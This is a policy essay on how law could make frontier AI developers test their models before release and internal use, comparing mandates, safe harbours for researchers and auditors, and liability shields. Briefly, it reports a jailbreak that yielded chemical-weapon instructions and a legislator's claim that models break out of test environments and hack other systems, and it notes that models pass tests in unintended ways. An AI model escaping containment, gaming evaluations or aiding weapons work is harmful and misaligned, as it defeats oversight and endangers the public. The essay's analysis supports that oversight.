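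The effects of AI that build up slowly are the closest match to the chemicals in Wagner's argument. Suppose that relying on an AI model for years makes some people worse at their jobs, or more isolated. These problems have many other causes, so a person who sued would need a large study of users to show that the model was responsible. The developer has the best data for such a study, but would gain few customers from a reassuring result and could face many lawsuits after a bad one. The model would also probably be replaced before a two-year study ended, and the developer could argue that the results did not apply to its current product.

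## Requiring evaluation evidence before a frontier AI model is released

REACH makes companies produce data by keeping unregistered chemicals off the market. Some lawmakers want a similar rule for frontier AI models, since customers give developers little reason to study rare failures or the risks of using a model inside the company. Under a market access condition for AI, a developer could not release a model until it had supplied evidence of what the model can do. Anyone who writes such a rule has to answer four questions:

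1. Which models does it cover?
2. What evidence must the developer supply?
3. Who judges the evidence?
4. What happens if the evidence is missing or inadequate?

The table gives the answers in the main laws and bills as of early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Which models | What evidence | Who judges it | If it is missing or inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or chosen by the European Commission | Evaluations, adversarial tests and documentation | The developer; the Commission can check later | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue; the Commission can require withdrawal |
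| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Access to the model for government tests | The Energy Department runs the tests but does not approve models | No release without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day |
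| FRONTIER Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A report on each new model; outside assessment of the largest developers | Licensed private verifiers | Fines; emergency orders against dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | The most advanced models | Assessment by independent verifiers | A regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including those used only internally | Tests against government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

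### Duties without approval in Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

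These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests, impose fines and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. After four months, there is little evidence of how it will use these powers. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a far shorter grace period than TSCA gave existing chemicals.

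Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still comply with the Act. A developer that signs must send the Commission's AI Office a report on its evaluations by the time it releases a model, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. The developer must normally involve independent evaluators. It must also give the model the tools and computing time that a realistic attacker would have, which addresses the problem of tests too weak to reveal a dangerous ability. But the developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report, so the arrangement is close to REACH.

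California and New York require less. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and risk assessments. In California they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. If a developer releases a model without the required report, the state can only seek a fine. California's maximum is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in in less than an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

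An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits before a model's release, and prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but later amendments removed it. Officials enforcing either prohibition would have had to show that a risk was unreasonable, which EPA found very hard to do under TSCA.

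### The bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme and require developers to submit their most powerful models to it before putting them on the market. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's referral to a Senate committee as its latest action.

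A developer would have to take part in the tests, but its model would not have to pass them. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later rules. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on what the tests showed about behaviour such as scheming and self-replication. The plan could recommend standards, licensing or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis by a research group that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Collecting data before setting a pass mark is sensible when nobody agrees on the right tests. But Congress might ignore the plan, leaving the country with a testing programme that could not stop the release of a model that did badly.

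Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill as introduced would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model by the time of its release. "Large" developers would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. "Very large" developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department.

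The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard is close to TSCA's original test and would have the same weakness when nobody had measured the risk well.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The Secretary could face the same catch-22 as EPA, because a developer that had tested little would leave little evidence to cite. The verifiers would reduce this problem, but only for very large developers, since no others would have one. They could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

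Two stronger proposals appeared in the week of 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act that Obernolte has not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also require models to meet government standards and allow the regulator to limit how fast a company's capabilities grow.

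SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would apply from January 2029. Congress would first have to start again with a new bill, because unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

The Trump administration has meanwhile built its own system. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing MONITOR's approval requirement as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31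 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop these arrangements more easily than a statute because they rest on executive action.

### Federal rules and stronger state laws

Three federal AI safety proposals in 2026 would also have overridden state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft released in June, combined safety rules with sweeping pre-emption (federal law overriding state law). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the pre-emption made it harmful overall. The July FRONTIER Act limited pre-emption to new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside verification and incident reporting, but this would still have covered the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators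 were working in September on another draft, which would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Two days after that report, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards written by the government and a federal minimum that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By December none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal a floor rather than a ceiling in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office.

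### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

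David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. It makes some economic sense, because an evaluation costs a small company about the same as a large one. A full set of tests costing $5 million would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop and 10 percent to one that took $50 million. Small chemical makers face the same disadvantage under REACH.

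Lawmakers can address most of this by exempting smaller firms. The July FRONTIER Act required a developer to hire a verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a developer that had spent $900 million would not have had to publish a framework or undergo an audit, however capable its model was.

Anthropic has also faced the opposite complaint. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. This is the more worrying form of influence, given that chemical companies helped work out the details of TSCA.

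### What a compute threshold misses

A threshold in computing operations resembles REACH's tonnage bands, since both are simple numbers that spare small producers. But tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, whereas computation is a rough guide to a model's ability and therefore to its hazard. Unlike tonnage, computation also becomes a worse guide over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of it.

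Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of five each year. An ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach would take 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> a year after that, which is below even the EU's threshold.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. On those figures, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a report when it released these models. Kaplan also said public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high, so regulators would need the developer's own figures to know which models the law covers.

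The threshold rule in the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is poorly designed. The regulator can raise the threshold but not lower it, even though it must consider efficiency gains, which would usually call for a lower number. The EU law is better designed because the Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it, for example because the model has many business users. The number of users is also closer to tonnage than computation is.

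Lawmakers could instead base the rule on what a model can do, but then someone has to test the model to find out whether the law requires tests. Chemical regulators deal with a similar problem by screening first and ordering expensive studies only when the results justify them. An AI law could similarly require a short set of tests on every new model from a large developer, and a full evaluation of any model that scored above a set level. The screen would have to change as models improved, or every model would soon exceed that level.

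### Who checks the evidence

Requiring evidence before release can produce files that are complete but contain poor evidence, as has often happened under REACH. An AI developer could likewise meet a simple reporting duty by filling in every required section with results from tests for biology, cyberattack and loss of control that were each run only once with a bare prompt.

The July FRONTIER Act does more than REACH to prevent this. A verifier would have to propose its own benchmarks and methods, and could get a licence only if the regulator found them adequate. It would lose the licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. It would also have a reason to look hard for problems, because it could lose the licence if a developer it had assessed turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

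But the developer would choose the verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The bill would require verifiers to show their independence from the industry and GAO to report on that independence every year. Neither requirement would stop developers from favouring the more lenient verifiers.

Government evaluators, as in SAFE, would not need developers' business, but they would depend on Congress for money and staff, and EPA has made little use of its power to order tests. The July FRONTIER text has the same weakness. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the text gives a new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules but creates the post in a single line of its definitions.

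### Models that never leave the company

A condition on release does not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use. REACH offers a precedent for closing this gap because it covers the manufacture of chemicals as well as their sale.

The AI laws mostly apply to models that companies put on the market, not to those they use only internally. The preamble to the EU's AI Act generally excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to what the company sells. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and the July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. SAFE would go furthest, by requiring government tests before a company uses a model internally.

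Jacobs says that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and the September coalition letter likewise asked for evaluation before both internal and external use. Automated research is another concern, and OpenAI sees early signs of AI speeding up AI development and expects this to increase competitive pressure, according to the policy framework reproduced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A narrower bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have a federal centre track how well AI systems can develop their successors, but would not restrict anyone.

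Internal use is harder to regulate than release because it has no obvious start date. A developer has to run a model to test it, and staff may begin using an early version while training continues. REACH handles a similar problem by applying lighter rules to research and to chemical intermediates that stay rigorously contained.

An AI law could work the same way. A developer could test a new model freely on isolated computers, but would need the full evidence before giving it access to the internet, the company's code or the training of another model. Inspectors would have to check that the computers were isolated, and evaluators working inside the company could do that better than a regulator reading reports.

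### Immature tests and slow reviews

Tests of AI models are not yet standardised, and models sometimes pass them in ways the testers did not intend. A legal requirement could therefore reward companies for passing bad tests, or fix today's methods in law. This is the best argument against setting a fixed pass mark now, but a weaker one against requiring any evidence, since a regulator can ask a developer to disclose its tools, prompts and number of attempts, and to hand over the records for others to check. Lawmakers can also leave the list of tests to rules that officials can update, as the EU does with the annexes to REACH.

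Waiting for better tests before requiring evidence is also risky. Few chemical companies sent EPA results from even a cheap, established test when the agency did not require them.

Delay is a more practical objection. If five developers each release eight new or substantially changed models a year, a regulator has 40 models to review. At 30 days per review, it needs between three and four teams working all year. At 90 days, it needs ten. With fewer teams, a queue forms, as happened with new chemicals at EPA. Delay can also reduce safety, because a model that is good at finding security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers.

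The regulator can shorten reviews by starting them during training and by reviewing small updates less closely. Under the original TSCA, a company could go ahead if the regulator missed its deadline, but since 2016 it has had to wait. For AI, it would be reasonable to let a developer release a model after a missed deadline if the model had passed a quick screen, and to make the developer wait if it had not. A backlog would then mostly delay the models with the most worrying results.

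### Open-weight and foreign models

Some developers release a model's weights, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. Critics of release conditions point out that a rule in one country would bind that country's companies, but people would still download models from elsewhere.

The case for checking a domestic developer's model before release is stronger when its weights are open. A company can switch off a model that customers reach through its servers, but nobody can recall the copies once thousands of people have downloaded them, so an emergency order would come too late. The July FRONTIER Act partly reflects this, listing the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that can call for a new risk assessment.

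Foreign models are harder to control. The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere that put a model on the European market, and its exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. REACH likewise binds importers, but customs officers can hold an unregistered solvent at the port and cannot do the same with a file on the internet. A government could still forbid cloud providers and other businesses from offering an unevaluated model, which would keep it out of most commercial products. It could do little about a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

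## Mandates, safe harbours and burden shifting compared for AI

Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would make AI developers test their models before release. Researchers and state lawmakers have proposed legal protections that might lead to more testing. People call most of these safe harbours, which is confusing because some protect outside researchers from AI companies and others protect AI companies from people their products have injured.

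### Outside researchers

A researcher can only find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent by asking it, which the company's terms of service forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly cut off an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work, and gave no warning or explanation. Meta's Llama models appealed to researchers partly because they could be downloaded and used without an account that the company could suspend.

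Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, was not to sue anyone who tested their models in good faith. The second, a technical safe harbour, was not to suspend those testers' accounts, and to offer an appeal if they did so by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days, and avoid harming users. Companies would not be the sole judges of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. These promises could not protect anyone from criminal charges.

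More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the idea in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). OpenAI had already extended its existing safe harbour to academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt.

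Progress since then has been uneven. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for researchers to report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. For jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, both companies required researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks was more open. Anyone could submit a finding, tell other affected companies, and publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic.

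Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that one reason companies don't respond may be fear of lawsuits, since a record of the flaw could help a victim prove negligence. An understaffed safety team would explain the lack of response equally well.

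### Certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes legal protection for developers that volunteer for certification. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and a developer certified by one of them would be audited every year. People harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model.

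Ball worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would otherwise write the first safety standards for AI, one lawsuit at a time. Ball also compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone company can't design its network to refuse fraudulent calls, but a developer can test how readily its model helps with fraud and train it to refuse.

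Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to use it because it would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong.

California considered a bill, SB 813, that offered broader protection from liability. Under the March 2025 version, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its model, unless the victim alleged intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear the losses. It also noted that the certifiers would audit their own independence, and that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, expected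 to qualify as one. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal.

Legislators first replaced the bill's complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The version that became law on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. It requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verifiers by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

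Other states are moving in the same direction. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verifiers, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot programme. Citizen Portal reports that a draft discussed in Ohio would bring back the presumption in favour of verified developers. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for another bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI backed away after public criticism.

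### Auditors and test records

Auditors face a different risk. If a small firm reports that a model is unsafe and the developer's share price falls, the developer could sue for far more than the firm earned from the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors may therefore turn down work on the riskiest systems. They recommend protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. If anyone disputes that an auditor did so, a court would decide afterwards.

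They also warn of a liability gap. If a model that passed an audit injures someone, the developer may say it relied on the auditor, while the auditor claims protection. The victim could then recover nothing. Keeping the developer fully liable would prevent this.

This protection is still mostly a recommendation. SB 813 requires verifiers to be independent but does not shield them from lawsuits. Developers can offer similar protection by contract, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests, although negotiating the terms makes an audit slower and more expensive to arrange. A shortage of willing auditors could also weaken the EU's Code of Practice. Its signatories may go without outside evaluators if they cannot find any after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

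A privilege for internal test results would go further by keeping a developer's own findings out of court. State environmental audit laws are a model for this, though the evidence on whether they helped is mixed. SB 813 does nearly the opposite by letting courts consider audits. American companies can already keep some material confidential by having lawyers commission the tests, but that privilege covers communications with the lawyers, not the underlying facts.

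### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

A developer can also put the burden of proof on itself. Many developers have adopted frontier safety policies, an idea that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces to 2023. These policies describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. Developers must then decide what to do when tests are inconclusive.

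Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could give that much help, but could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

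The decision resembles the tenfold safety margin that EPA applies to pesticides when it lacks data on children. In both cases, uncertainty leads to stricter treatment, and better evidence can justify relaxing it. But Congress imposed the pesticide rule, whereas Anthropic wrote its own rule and can change it.

Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to pause if it could not provide the safeguards a model needed. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse this change and to replace its qualitative thresholds with measurable ones. The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do.

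Anthropic's policy still commits it to outside audits, and the index ranked the company first overall. But a company that promises to add safeguards when it is unsure, but not to stop when no safeguard is good enough, has shifted the burden only for dangers it already knows how to control. Vague thresholds weaken the promise further because they give the company more room to decide that it has ruled a danger out.

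### The cures in the worked example

In the earlier example, a company earns 96 if it sells a product untested and 84 if it tests first, because victims rarely recover damages and a bad test result would cost the company 70 in lost sales.

The example assumes that the company knows these odds, cares only about its average earnings, and can pay any damages in full. It also assumes that the test is always right and that the company acts on a bad result. The clearest difference for AI developers is the cost of a bad result, since they can often add safeguards and keep selling. The last column of the table assumes that safeguards costing 20 remove the danger, so testing earns 94.

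| Cure | What makes testing pay if a bad result costs 70 | What makes testing pay if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | An expected penalty above 12 | An expected penalty above 2 |
| Reward for testing | More than 12 | More than 2 |
| Adverse inference against untested products | Victims recover more than 40% of the time | Victims recover more than 15% of the time |
| Privilege for test results | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself |
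| Liability shield for tested products | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself |

If a regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 48 in the first case and 8 in the second.

The privilege fails because hiding a bad result still earns only 94. If a complete fix costs 8, testing earns 96.4 and becomes the better choice. But the company would earn the same without a privilege, because once it has removed the danger, nobody gets hurt and the test record can't be used against it.

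A privilege keeping test records secret can change whether a company tests when the fix is cheap but incomplete. Suppose a fix costing 4 prevents three quarters of the harm. If the test record stays secret and victims still recover damages a tenth of the time, the company earns 96.2 by testing and fixing the product. If the record comes out and raises victims' chance of recovery to a half, the company earns only 92.2 and would rather not test. Many AI safeguards are incomplete in this way, so the argument for a privilege is stronger for AI than the simple example suggests.

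A liability shield is worth nothing to a company that runs the good test, because the company finds and removes every danger and has no liability left. Real tests miss some dangers, so a shield has some value in practice. But before testing, the company in the example expects to pay victims only 4, so a shield can save it at most 4.

The quality of the test is a bigger problem. Suppose a company can satisfy a mandate with a test that costs 1 and catches only 30 percent of dangerous products. If a bad result costs 70, the company earns 92 with this weak test and 84 with the good one. Society's net benefit is 84 with the good test, 66.8 with the weak one and 60 with none. A mandate that accepts any test therefore achieves less than a third of the possible gain. To get the company to use the good test, the regulator has to recognise the weak one and impose an expected penalty of more than 8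 for using it.

Cheaper safeguards reduce the temptation to use the weak test but don't remove it. If a bad result costs 20, the company earns 95 with the weak test and 94 with the good one. A shield from lawsuits makes the choice worse. If a lenient certifier accepts the weak test, the shielded company earns 97.8, more than it could earn by testing well or not testing. Society still does somewhat better than with no test, but people injured by the dangers the test missed get no compensation.

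Anthropic's approach to Opus 4 does better in the example. If a company must add the safeguards costing 20 unless it can rule out the danger, it earns 80 without testing and 94 with the good test. The weak test would not help much, because passing it lowers the chance that the product is dangerous only from 20 percent to about 15 percent. But if the rule is voluntary, the company can earn 96 by dropping the rule.

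### Costs, victims and regulators

The example leaves out much of what matters in choosing between these cures, including what the public gets to see.

| Cure | Who bears the cost | What the public learns | Quality of the tests | Effect on victims' claims | Regulator needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Developers | Whatever the law makes public | Poor unless someone checks | Helps if results are available | A very capable one |
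| Reward | Taxpayers or customers | Depends on the terms | Depends on who checks | Little direct effect | One that can judge tests |
| Adverse inference | Developers that skip tests | What comes out in court | Judges have to decide what is adequate | Strengthens them | None, but courts need experts |
| Privilege | Developers; victims lose evidence | Very little | Perhaps franker, but hard to check | Weakens them | A modest one |
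| Shield for certified developers | Developers; victims bear some losses | Perhaps a certificate and a summary | Depends on the certifier | Blocks or weakens them | One that can supervise certifiers |
| Protection for outside researchers | Researchers and their funders | Often the full finding, after a delay | Uneven, but open to criticism | Provides evidence | None |
| Protection for auditors | Developers pay the auditors | Usually a summary | Better if auditors fear lawsuits less | Little, if developers stay liable | A body that sets audit standards |

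Developers can pass some of their costs on to customers, so the second column shows only who pays first. Rewards are harder to design for AI than for drugs. Six more months without competition can be worth a lot of money to the maker of an old drug, but an AI model may be out of date by then.

An adverse inference would probably work best where a developer kept records of use but skipped an obvious test. It would do little about a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Shields have a similar weakness. Ball suggests that lawmakers could withdraw the shield for disasters that cause more than, say, $500 million in damage, but a developer facing a far larger claim might go bankrupt with or without the shield.

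### The case for mandates

A mandate applies even to the developers that least want to know what their models can do, and it can cover models they use only internally. In a June 2026 essay, before he proposed the waiting period for stronger models, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes. He wanted qualified third parties to test the models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government to block any that failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the essay as evidence of growing industry support for compulsory testing.

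The reply is that aviation regulators can draw on decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering tests. An AI regulator would have neither, and developers might meet its requirements with weak tests, as many chemical companies have met REACH's requirements with poor dossiers. This problem is serious for a fixed pass mark, but less serious for a rule, also proposed by Anthropic in June, that requires developers to let independent evaluators choose the tests and publish their conclusions.

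### The case for safe harbours

Safe harbours for researchers and auditors cost governments little and could start immediately because companies can adopt them without a new law. They also draw on people a regulator could not easily hire. Outsiders have found jailbreaks that developers missed. Research by a co-author of the jailbreak article found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of the four frontier models it covered.

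A safe harbour permits testing but does not require anyone to do it, and a company that would rather not know what testers might find can refuse to offer one. Lawmakers could prevent such refusals by making protection for good-faith researchers compulsory, but researchers would still be unable to examine a model that the company has not released.

The case for shielding developers is weaker. SB 813's original shield would have taken claims away from injured people in return for certificates of unknown quality. Without the shield, developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit, but customers may give them another reason. A witness at the Ohio hearing expected schools and health-care buyers to be among the first to prefer verified products.

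### Combining them

The cures can reinforce one another. In the original example, neither an expected penalty of 6 nor raising victims' chance of recovering damages to 30 percent is enough on its own to make a company test. Together they reduce the earnings from an untested product to 82, below the 84 from testing. If regulators and courts treat the weak test as no test, a company that uses it earns even less, 80.4.

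For AI, a sensible combination would require independent testing before release and before risky internal use, and would protect evaluators and outside researchers who act in good faith. Developers would have to apply strong safeguards whenever the tests could not rule out a serious danger. They would stay liable to victims, and courts could treat a good audit as evidence of care, as SB 813 already allows. Regulators would waive fines for problems that a developer reports promptly, which would encourage disclosure without weakening victims' claims.

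Critics can fairly object that this approach depends more than the alternatives on good evaluators and on a regulator able to tell a strong test from a weak one, both of which are scarce. A legislature might also pass only the parts that industry likes. It therefore makes sense to start with protection for researchers and auditors, which needs little new administrative machinery and would help to train the people a mandate depends on. A liability shield should wait until certifiers have a record that outsiders can check, because lawmakers would find the shield hard to withdraw once developers relied on it.
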